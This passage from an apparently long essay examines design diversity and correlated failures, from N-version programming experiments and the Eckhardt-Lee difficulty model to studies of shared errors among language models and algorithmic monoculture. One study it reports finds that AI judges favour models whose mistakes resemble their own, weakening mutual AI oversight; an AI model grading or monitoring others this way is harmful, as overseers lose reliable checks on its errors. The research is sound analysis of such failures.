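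Neither experiment was designed to answer Hatton's question, as Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge. Their modelling suggested that dependence between versions can rise or fall as the versions improve, and that predicting which will happen is very difficult. If so, nobody can assume that diversity is always better value.

The 2009 blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* describes an analysis by Lui Sha, who asked whether a team with limited time should write one reliable program or three that vote on the output. He almost always favored one. According to the post, even small probabilities of correlated faults greatly reduce the reliability that voting can add, so other kinds of fault tolerance give better value.

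A less expensive form of diversity is to give identical copies slightly different inputs. The review *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment in which Ammann and Knight took inputs that had made the 1986 student programs fail and tried slightly altered versions. Depending on the fault, the probability of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99 per cent. The review also cites a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The pair survived 82 per cent of software failures, because many faults appear only when a machine is in a particular state, and the other machine was in a different one. Copies of a superintelligence working in different places would also receive different inputs, so a flaw that needs a rare trigger might not affect them all at once. A false belief that affects nearly every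 decision would be like the faults near 99 per cent in Ammann and Knight's experiment, where altering the input rarely helped.

### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Cost was one of the main obstacles to N-version programming, and AI has lowered it. A coding agent is an AI system that can write a program, run it and correct its own errors, so a researcher can obtain dozens of versions without recruiting dozens of teams. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five agent systems running 23 AI models between them. Each model attempted the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 attempts. Of these, 48 met the same entry requirement of 200 correct test cases. Of the other 21, twelve did not produce the required program, five produced programs that crashed immediately, and four produced programs that gave wrong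 answers.

On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. If the programs failed independently, 115 coincident failures would be expected, but the researchers counted 429. The excess is smaller than in 1986, but the worst program inflates the expected number, because a program that fails on 1 per cent of inputs will fail alongside others by chance. Five coincident failures would be expected among the 17 Rust programs alone and three among the 13 Pascal programs, but each group had 419.

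Programs written in different languages or by different agent systems still often failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues could compare failure patterns for 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, and in 81 of them both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The same was true of 87 of the 158 comparable pairs from different agent systems.

The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which two of the 15 launch conditions require. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake will report that the points do not fit in a circle of radius 6, although they do.

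Ron and colleagues then formed every possible trio of programs, 17,296 in all, and let each trio vote. Single programs averaged 387 failures per million inputs, and trios averaged 131. Of the trios, 11,844 (68 per cent) never failed, compared with 56 per cent of the single programs. The worst trio failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst program. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy despite the shared failures.

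The average combines two very different effects. The worst program alone accounts for about 218 of the 387 failures (10,469 divided by 48), and voting eliminated nearly all of that. Voting was much less effective against the error that caused 419 failures. The published counts fit 18 of the 48 programs sharing that error. If so, it contributed about 157 failures to the average for single programs. The wrong answer wins the vote in the 5,406 trios that contain at least two of those 18 programs. Averaged over all the trios, that comes to 131 failures, which is the whole average that remained after voting. Voting therefore removed only about a sixth of the failures from the shared error.

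The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', with 387 failures per million against 698, but their trios were less reliable, with 131 against 37. The two experiments used different random inputs and reference programs, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, they suggest that a group of individually better programs can be less reliable together if more of their mistakes are the same.

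Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits two conditions about angles, where the wording allows two methods that give different answers after rounding. It fits the circle mistake less well, because the question of whether points can fit inside a circle is clear enough and the programs got the geometry wrong. The study's results also bear on Hatton's question, since none of the 11 accepted programs from one agent system, OpenAI's Codex, failed on any of the million inputs. A developer who had known this beforehand would have done better to use one of those programs than a randomly chosen trio.

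### Twelve models on 224 problems

The launch-interceptor program is only one problem, and its difficult spots may be unusual. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 language models on 224 programming-contest problems. The models wrote solutions in five programming languages in response to three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for unconventional solutions. Unlike agents, they could not run and correct their code. The researchers discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests, much as the earlier experiments had used an entrance test.

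For each pair of solutions, they compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance, given how many each failed separately. On average, about 66 per cent of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. The figure rose to 72 per cent on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. Part of this overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, which the calculation does not account for.

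The researchers also measured how much voting improved reliability, as a share of the improvement expected if failures were independent. Groups of three solutions achieved 0.43 of that improvement and groups of five achieved 0.44. The average probability of solving a problem completely was 0.88 for one solution, 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. These rounded figures imply that five solutions would have reached roughly 0.95 if their failures had been independent.

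Using different models mattered most. Groups of three solutions from one model achieved only 0.27 of the possible improvement and groups of five only 0.24, so the extra solutions did not help. Mixing languages did slightly better than using one, at 0.44 against 0.37. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. If the same held for a superintelligence, asking one system to approach a question in several ways would be a weak substitute for consulting a system of different origin.

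The pair of models whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 0.69 of the possible improvement in groups of five. But no combination did better than the strongest single model, GPT-OSS, which solved 98 per cent of problems alone, while the most reliable pair solved 97 per cent. As with the Codex programs, though, choosing the strongest model requires knowing which one it is.

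To find out why solutions failed, Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it. Programs that fail in different patterns can therefore share a misunderstanding, which might cause them to fail together on untested inputs.

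### From small programs to large systems

All these programs are small. The students' versions ran from 327 to 1,004 lines, while Knight and Leveson considered a medium-sized program to have 50,000 lines or more. Large systems have many faults in the connections between their parts, which a small exercise cannot reveal. The 1986 experiment and the version with coding agents also used the same specification, so they cannot show how often shared mistakes arise on other tasks. The contest problems are more varied, but they are precise and self-contained. Nogueira and colleagues regard this as the most favourable case for independence, because real projects have vaguer requirements that allow more shared misunderstandings.

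All 27 programmers in the 1986 experiment were students, and 21 of them had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Professionals would probably make fewer mistakes, but not necessarily more varied ones. Knight and Leveson thought that students' mistakes might well be more random than professionals'. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience made mistakes that caused failures on the same inputs as the mistakes of a student with none.

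Evidence from large systems is thinner, because manufacturers publish little of it. Airbus used diverse software on the A320, A330 and A340, and railway companies used it in signalling. Littlewood and colleagues found no reports attributing a catastrophic failure of such a system to software design faults. They thought it reasonable to believe that diversity had helped, but could not tell how much. When one version disagrees with the others, the cause may be a design fault that the vote has corrected, or a passing hardware fault that identical copies would have tolerated equally well.

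Engineers also cannot measure the reliability of such a system simply by running it. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a protection system must handle about 46,000 demands without failing before engineers can be 99 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The usual target for catastrophic failures of flight-control software is one in a billion per hour, which is far too low to confirm by testing.

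Boeing decided against diverse software for its 777, though it did use different processors. Keeping the versions separate would have required restricting communication between software engineers and system engineers, and Boeing regarded that communication as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements.

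## Why do separate designs share failures?

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled mathematically the idea that some parts of a problem are harder than others. They showed that when difficulty varies from one input to the next, programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams that wrote them worked in complete isolation.

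### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee treat writing a program as a random draw from all the programs a specification could lead to, some of them likelier than others. The difficulty function, θ(x), is the probability that a program drawn this way fails on a given input x. If θ(x) is 0.1, an average of one program in ten fails on x.

Inputs are random too, because a system in use meets some of them often and others rarely. The probability p that a random version fails on a random input is the average of θ, weighted by how often each input comes up. In symbols, with E for "average",

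p = E[θ].

Suppose that 99 per cent of inputs cause no version to fail, and that each of the remaining 1 per cent causes a tenth of versions to fail. Then p = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, so a version fails on average once in a thousand inputs.

### Why two versions fail together

Draw two versions separately and give both the same input x. Each fails with probability θ(x). Neither team influenced the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives the overall rate:

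P(both fail) = E[θ²].

The variance of a quantity measures how much it varies. It equals the average of the square minus the square of the average, so Var(θ) = E[θ²] − p². Rearranging,

P(both fail) = p² + Var(θ).

If two versions failed independently, the probability of both failing would be p², without the added variance in difficulty across inputs. That variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. On average, then, separately developed versions are never less likely to fail together than independent ones, and they are more likely to whenever difficulty varies. Eckhardt and Lee thought constant difficulty unlikely in most applications.

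In the worked example, two versions both fail on a hard input with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Hard inputs come up 1 per cent of the time, so the pair fails together at a rate of 0.0001. If the versions failed independently, the rate would be 0.000001, a hundred times lower. Two identical copies would always fail together, at a rate of 0.001, so having a second team write its own version makes joint failure ten times less likely than copying the first team's program.

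Two versions can fail independently on every input and still not fail independently overall, because one version's failure is evidence that the input is hard. If the first version fails, the input must be one of the hard 1 per cent, so the second version's chance of failing on it is 10 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. In general, once one version has failed, the chance that the other fails on the same input is p + Var(θ)/p.

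Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 expected if the coins were independent. The difference arises because the same condition affects both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

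Programs that hardly ever fail can still share nearly all their failures, so reliability does not imply independence. If programs instead had the same 0.6 probability of failing on each input, they would be very unreliable, but their failures would be independent.

### Voting, and when more voters make it worse

With three versions and a majority vote, the probability of failure on a given input is 3θ² − 2θ³, where θ is the probability that a single version fails on that input. On a hard input this is 3(0.1)² − 2(0.1)³ = 0.028, and since 1 per cent of inputs are hard, the overall failure rate is 0.00028. If the versions failed independently, the rate would be 0.000003. The vote therefore makes the system about 3.6 times more reliable than a single version, compared with more than 300 times under independence.

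Redundancy helps less when failures are concentrated on a few inputs. In every row of the table below, a single version fails on one input in a thousand.

| Where versions fail | Two versions fail together | Vote of three fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every input defeats 0.1% of versions | 0.000001 | 0.000003 |
| 1% of inputs defeat 10% of versions | 0.0001 | 0.00028 |
| 0.2% of inputs defeat 50% of versions | 0.0005 | 0.001 |
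| 1 input in 600 defeats 60% of versions | 0.0006 | 0.00108 |
| 0.1% of inputs defeat every version | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The top row shows programs that fail independently. The bottom row has the same failure rates as identical copies, although its programs may have nothing in common except the inputs that make them fail.

A vote of three stops helping when θ reaches one half, as it does for three computers. Above one half, each extra pair of voters makes a wrong majority more likely. When θ is 0.6, a vote of three fails 65 per cent of the time and a vote of five 68 per cent, and the failure rate approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows.

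Real tasks may contain both kinds of hard input. If the worked example also includes one input in 10,000 with a difficulty of 0.6, a vote of three fails at a rate of about 0.00034, and a vote of thirteen at about 0.00008. Beyond thirteen, the rate climbs towards 0.0001, because extra voters prevent few further failures on the inputs most versions get right and make failure more likely on those most versions get wrong. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their examples, where seven versions did best. They also proved that if θ never exceeds one half, a majority vote is on average at least as reliable as a single version.

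Voting can still fail often when the difficulty is below one half. The coding agents' circle mistake probably had a θ of about 0.375 on the inputs that triggered it. At that θ, the voting formula gives a failure probability of 0.32, so voting helped little.

Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty functions, so they constructed some that they considered plausible. In one of them, versions never fail on about 99 per cent of inputs, no input causes more than a tenth of versions to fail, and the average version fails on two inputs in 10,000. Voting among five versions cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas it would cut it more than 100,000-fold if versions failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, instead of the five that would be enough with independent failures.

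### Different methods

All the teams in this model draw from the same population of programs. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, considered teams that work by different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, θA or θB, because what trips up a programmer using one method may be easy with another. Both versions fail on input x with probability θA(x) × θB(x), and averaging over inputs gives

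P(both fail) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard under one method tend to be hard under the other, and negative if they tend to be easy under the other. When it is negative, the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Engineers call it forced diversity when a project manager requires the teams to use different methods instead of hoping that differences will arise by themselves.

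Suppose each method has its own hard 1 per cent of inputs, again with a difficulty of 0.1. If both methods have the same hard inputs, the pair fails together at the old rate of 0.0001. If they share half their hard inputs, the rate drops to 0.00005. If they share none, the pair never fails together and the covariance is −0.000001. To fail together less often than independent methods would, the two must share fewer than one in a hundred of their hard inputs, which is hard to achieve.

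The average of (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, and expanding the square shows that E[θAθB] is at most the average of E[θA²] and E[θB²]. So if two A programs would fail together as often as two B programs, an A program and a B program would fail together no more often than either pair. A manager who has no reason to prefer one method should use both. Littlewood and colleagues report an extension to systems that need only one working version. With five versions and three equally good methods, splitting the versions 2-2-1 among the methods is better than splitting them 3-1-1.

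This requires equally good methods and a system in which one working version is enough. Suppose programs written by method B fail on 30 per cent of B's hard inputs, and half of those inputs are also hard under A. An A program and a B program then fail together at a rate of 0.00015, while two A programs, though less diverse, fail together at a rate of 0.0001.

With majority voting, diversity can make a system less reliable even when the methods are equally good. For example, three rare kinds of input might each make up 0.05 per cent of the total. Programs built with method A always fail on kinds 1 and 2, those built with B on 2 and 3, and those built with C on 1 and 3. Each program fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs, and so does a vote of three A programs. A vote of one A, one B and one C fails on 0.15 per cent, because two of the programs are wrong on each of the three kinds. A system that needed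 only one correct program would never fail with the same three.

### Does forcing diversity work?

Nobody has statistical evidence that forced diversity is effective in general. Littlewood and Strigini (2000) give several reasons in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*. There are too many combinations of languages, tools, algorithms and testing methods to try them all. Experiments are expensive, and a benefit found in one system may not carry over to another. They also expect the value of each practice to change with the product, the company and the budget.

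The existing results are scattered and mixed. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation between difficulty functions in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment where researchers had planted errors in programs. Littlewood and colleagues describe the second case as rather contrived, but it proves that negative correlation is possible. Among AI-written programs, switching models helped more than switching languages or prompts.

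Engineers often trust functional diversity more, where the channels measure different things. One channel of a reactor's protection system might measure temperature while the other measures pressure. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, consider this a good way to pursue reliability but conclude that engineers cannot assume the channels will fail independently. The same plant conditions might cause problems for both channels, for instance by overloading both computers at once, and both may rely on equivalent building blocks such as standard mathematical functions.

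Managers also choose methods by the mistakes they prevent, while safety depends on the failures those mistakes cause. A measure might eliminate shared mistakes that almost never cause failures and leave the one that does. Littlewood and Strigini still recommend any measure that is cheap, plausible and free of obvious side effects. But they consider plain separation of the teams the basic step, partly because much human error is random and separation is enough to make random errors differ between teams.

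One argument for very high reliability relies on a backup simple enough that it might contain no design faults. The Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, for example, has a complex software-based protection system and a simpler hard-wired one behind it. Littlewood and colleagues give an illustration in which the main system fails on one demand in 1,000 and the backup has a one-in-10,000 chance of containing any design fault. The two then fail together through design faults on at most one demand in ten million. Multiplying these numbers is easier to defend than multiplying two systems' failure rates, because it doesn't require two faulty systems to fail independently, only that a mistake in verifying the backup is unrelated to whether the main system fails on a given demand. However, a backup this simple can do very little.

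### Where shared difficulty comes from

A common specification is an obvious source of shared failures. If it is wrong or vague about some input, every team that works from it risks the same mistake, as the coding agents did with the conditions about angles.

Common training is harder to see. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, note that staff from similar schools may have the same "mental blind spots" even if they never meet. Shared blind spots raise θ on certain inputs for everyone, so the original model already covers them. Similar curricula may explain why students at two universities made the same mistakes in 1986.

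Separate designs also share failures when their teams rely on the same source. Two teams that look up a formula in the same handbook will copy the same misprint, and two that use the same code library will inherit its bugs.

Some problems are hard for everyone. The rounding that spoiled the cosine comparisons in 1986 doesn't depend on who writes the program or where they studied, so isolating the teams doesn't prevent the shared failure. A manager could instead change the task, for example by telling one team not to compare cosines.

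Events during a project can also cause shared failures. Suppose that, in the worked example, versions fail on the hard inputs only if the manager sends a misleading clarification of the specification. This happens in half of all projects, and a fifth of versions then fail on those inputs. Averaged over projects, a tenth of versions still fail there, so p is still 0.001. But both teams receive the same message, so the chance that both fail on a hard input is 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, twice what it was, and the pair fails together at a rate of 0.0002. Salako and Strigini add a third term to the formula to account for such shared influences. They prove that when two teams follow the same process, replacing a shared influence with two separate ones of the same kind never makes the pair less reliable on average. In this example, the change would bring the rate back to 0.0001.

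The manager may still be right to give both teams a clarification. Suppose it removes the difficulty entirely in half of all projects and does no harm in the rest. The pair then fails together at a rate of 0.00005, half the rate for two teams who receive no clarification. Boeing rejected diverse software on the 777 because it worried that communication between teams would make them less independent. Salako and Strigini object that this presents a false choice between complete isolation and no diversity. Two teams that exchange some information might do better than either.

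### From programs to minds

The derivation requires a population of problem-solvers, a set of problems and a way of choosing solvers separately, none of which is specific to software. Littlewood and colleagues say it can also describe mistakes by different people performing the same task. If some patients are harder to diagnose than others, two doctors who never confer will misdiagnose the same patients more often than they would by chance. The same should be true of two AI systems.

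Shared failures make a second opinion less valuable. In the worked example, a second solver would be right about nine of every ten inputs that the first gets wrong, rather than the 999 in 1,000 expected if their failures were independent. Improving the solvers can increase the fraction of failures they share. Suppose there are two kinds of hard input: the same 1 per cent as before, which a tenth of solvers get wrong, and one in 10,000 that nine tenths get wrong. A solver fails at a rate of 0.00109, and about 17 per cent of its failures are shared with a given other solver. If better training eliminates every failure on the first kind, solvers become twelve times more reliable, but a pair still fails together about half as often as before, and 90 per cent of the remaining failures are shared. Training that eliminated failures on the hardest inputs would instead reduce the shared fraction.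 Littlewood and colleagues likewise found that a better development process can make diversity more or less valuable.

A mind checking its own work faces a similar problem. Suppose a check misses half of all faults. If each fault has an even chance of being missed each time, a second check leaves only a quarter of them. But if the missed half are faults the check can't detect, repeating it finds nothing new. Littlewood and colleagues show that assuming independence between repeated uses of one fault-finding method always gives results that are too optimistic, while different methods used together can in principle do better than independence would predict.

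The analogy with software fits factual beliefs better than goals. A program's specification settles what counts as a failure, and the world settles whether a belief is true, but goals have no comparable standard. If two superintelligences want different things, each may succeed by its own standard, so θ has no meaning until somebody says whose standard applies.

Nobody can describe the population of possible superintelligences or say how likely each one is. Even for ordinary software, estimating θ would take many separately written versions, which only experiments provide. The formulas also give averages over all the pairs that teams might produce, and a particular pair may share every failure or none. A world with two or three great powers would be a single sample, so the average might be a poor guide to it.

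The model also takes the inputs as given. Programs in a reactor do not select their inputs, but minds act on the world and so help determine which problems they face next. Minds may also face attackers. An attacker who knew which inputs were hard would use only those, and a pair in the worked example would then fail together 1 per cent of the time instead of 0.01 per cent.

Minds can also learn from one another, which may spread an error or correct it. Salako and Strigini considered software teams that send each other questions and suggestions, but they had no general rule for telling whether this would make the pair more reliable.

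## How alike are the errors of today's AI models?

The difficulty function predicts that separately built minds will share some failures, but not how many. Today's AI models offer a way to estimate the number, because many companies build them and researchers often give hundreds of models the same questions. Copies of one model share all their weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what a model does. Rival models have different weights, but their makers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. The case against a singleton assumes that its parts would fail together, as copies do, and that the powers in a plural world would not. Evidence from rival models bears mainly on the second assumption.

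### Wrong in the same way

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. Stanford's Helm covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options each. The leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. For each pair of models, the researchers measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong. Counting agreement on correct answers would have made any two good models look alike.

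Helm questions have three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. The average pair did so 60 per cent of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, the average pair matched 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent expected by chance. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance.

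Models' errors are alike partly because the models share origins. On Hugging Face, having the same developer added about 7 percentage points to a pair's agreement, and having the same base architecture added about 8. Some connections are harder to see. A Google model and one sold by the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the Helm questions both got wrong, so using both would have added almost no diversity. Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between the two.

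More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different developers. The Helm regression predicts 60 per cent agreement between two models of average accuracy from different developers, and about 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

### How a test can exaggerate

Mistakes in the answer key could produce a similar pattern. Suppose two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and make independent mistakes. They take a test of 1,000 four-option questions, 30 of which have the wrong answer in the key. On the 970 questions with a correct key, both models are wrong about ten times and give the same wrong answer about three times. On the other 30, both are marked wrong about 28 times, and in about 24 of those cases they both gave the correct answer. In total, both are marked wrong on about 38 questions and give the same answer on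 about 28 of them, or 73 per cent.

If the models were right only 70 per cent of the time, the same faulty key would produce a match rate of about 40 per cent. A few bad keys can therefore make better models appear to share more errors even when they share none.

Tempting wrong answers also raise the figure. If 80 per cent of the models that miss a question choose one option, and the rest divide evenly between the other two, two independent models that both miss it will match 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and ignores differences in question difficulty. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident in the wrong answers they shared on 46 science questions, and suggests flawed questions, shared training biases and misconceptions as possible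 explanations. The sample was too small to rule out coincidence.

Models that choose a tempting wrong option have made a real mistake, unlike models marked wrong because of a bad answer key. The difference matters for safety because a majority vote would repeat the real mistake, whether it came from a shared flaw in training or from a question that would trick almost anyone.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the leaderboard data by estimating each question's difficulty and each model's ability, then looking for agreement beyond what those estimates predicted. On Helm, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. On Hugging Face, some of it remained and seemed to follow the models' origins rather than their strengths in particular subjects.

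This method also has a blind spot, because it estimates a question's difficulty from the models' answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked independent, since any question they all missed counted as hard. Their similarity showed only when the analysis included other companies' models. If every existing model made the same error, the method would attribute it to the question's difficulty. Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

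The raw rate of shared failure, after correcting for errors in the answer key, matters most to someone relying on rival systems to catch each other's mistakes. The adjusted rate is more useful for deciding whether greater diversity would help, because diversity can do little about a question that is hard for every possible design.

### Are better models more alike?

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured likeness with a score they call CAPA:

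κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 81.3 per cent of them. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, their score is (0.90 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.46. Independent models score 0, and models that always agree score 1. The full version of the score also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a confident one.

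Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate the models, the more similar their errors. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and changing the architecture did not seem to be enough to prevent it. They also found that AI judges give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own, which could weaken any system in which models check each other.

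They concluded that difficulty was not a significant cause of the trend, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. Jo and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, because their estimates of each question's difficulty explained much of the agreement that the CAPA baseline had left unexplained.

Newer models share errors too. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including versions of GPT-5.6, Grok, Mistral, Qwen and IBM's Granite, on ten sets of questions. Because some wrong options attract more models than others, they used the other 36 models' wrong answers to estimate how often a pair would choose the same wrong answer by chance. Shared errors still exceeded this baseline, by roughly 9 to 17 per cent of the largest possible excess, depending on how alike the pair's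 writing was. The baseline does not account for some questions being harder than others, so difficulty may explain part of the excess.

The two researchers measured how similar the models' writing was with a file-compression program, which can shorten a text further if it has already processed one with similar patterns. Pairs of models whose ordinary answers had the least in common shared about half as much excess error as the most similar pairs. Differences in meaning alone did not predict how much excess error a pair shared. The researchers have not yet tested whether teams of models chosen this way perform better.

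*FinGREAT* (2026) tested 44 models, including the leading ones of autumn 2026, on classifying 483 passages from financial documents. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were equally accurate. Each misclassified 35 passages, including 27 that both got wrong. If their errors had been independent, both would have failed on only about 2.5 passages (35 × 35 / 483). When one model failed, the other failed 77 per cent of the time, compared with about 4 per cent for the pairs of nuclear components. Some of the passages may be ambiguous, and the published analysis does not identify the cause of the shared errors.

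*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) measured how far models' answers deviated from what 62 tasks required. The errors of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, compared with an average of 0.90 for eight weaker models. This reverses the trend in the leaderboard data, though 62 tasks is a small sample. Whether the best models are the most alike seems to depend on the task and on how researchers score it.

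Correlations between forecasting errors are especially easy to misread. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as causes. All three are plausible, but the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who said 50 per cent every time would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would vary only with the outcomes.

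### When every model fails

Pairs of models can often fail together even if the whole group never does. Suppose a test has four equally common kinds of question. Model A fails on kinds 1 and 2, B on kinds 1 and 3, and C on kinds 2 and 3. Each model fails half the time and each pair fails together a quarter of the time, but the three never all fail together. If C instead fails on kinds 1 and 4, each model and each pair fails as often as before, but all three fail together a quarter of the time.

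A system that can only choose among its members' answers, by voting or by picking one member for each question, must fail whenever all of them are wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 companies, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted that all would fail on only 2.3 per cent, so the pairwise correlations alone underestimated how often the whole group fails.

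The excess is nine or ten problems, so that many faulty answer keys could explain it. In the financial test, by contrast, all 44 models were wrong on only two of the 483 passages, although the two leading models shared most of their mistakes. With so many models, at least one was very likely to be right, but a user would still need to know which one.

In a smaller group of 15 models, Chen also compared pairs from the same company with pairs from different ones, and the errors were only slightly less alike between companies. The correlation between errors was 0.53 within companies and 0.46 between them on a mixture of easier tests, and 0.40 and 0.38 on a harder one.

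### Open-ended answers

Many of the decisions a governing AI would face have no single correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied how alike models' responses are when many answers are acceptable. In their best-known example, they asked 25 models, 50 times each, to write a metaphor about time. They reported that the responses formed only two main clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other comparing it to a weaver.

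Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues repeated the exercise with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026). They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Of 750 answers, 80.5 per cent used the river and 13.6 per cent the weaver, and some answers offered several metaphors. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the example exaggerated how uniform the models are in general.

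They also questioned the baseline. Jiang and colleagues had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, and 20 to 32 per cent of these pairs passed the original threshold for similarity. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so the answers do converge somewhat. Neither study had a comparable set of human answers, and many people might also choose the river.

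Agreement of this kind would become a failure if most systems settled on the same bad policy. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changes to the prompt reliably produced more variety, so the models can give answers that they seldom give by default.

### When a better algorithm leaves everyone worse off

Rivals may also end up with the same design because each chooses the best one available. Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that firms can each gain by adopting a shared algorithm that is more accurate than their own judgement, yet all be worse off once everyone has adopted it.

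In a small example, two firms each hire one person from the same three applicants, only one of whom is outstanding. The firms choose in random order. Each firm's own recruiter recognises the outstanding applicant 80 per cent of the time, independently of the other firm's recruiter, while a commercial algorithm does so 90 per cent of the time. A recruiter or algorithm that fails to recognise the outstanding applicant ranks that applicant last. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant.

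| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 48% | 44% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 54% | 45% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding applicant then falls from 48 to 45 per cent because, although the algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, sharing it removes an independent second look. With two recruiters, the applicant misses out only if both make a mistake, which happens 4 per cent of the time, whereas the shared algorithm makes that mistake 10 per cent of the time.

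Kim and colleagues tested these ideas in simulated hiring markets, using real CVs and job descriptions. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen AI model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview, about 20 per cent of applicants received no interview. If the firms had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable. In a fuller simulation, firms were worst at hiring the best people when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the latest model from each AI company, although these models were more alike than models picked at random, so accuracy mattered more than diversity. Applicants who found work under a single model tended to get jobs they preferred, because they could choose among several offers.

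The harm may also be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss of welfare in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk there. But a firm that makes a hiring mistake loses one good employee, and these models do not cover cases where one shared mistake could be irreversible. Rival powers could also lose their diversity without anyone planning it, if each bought the best available AI system.

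### Copies of one model

Copies of a model do not always give the same answer, because models choose their words partly at random and each copy may receive different instructions. But they are much less use to one another than their number suggests. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model. The number of independent forecasters that N such agents are worth is

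N / (1 + (N − 1) × 0.68).

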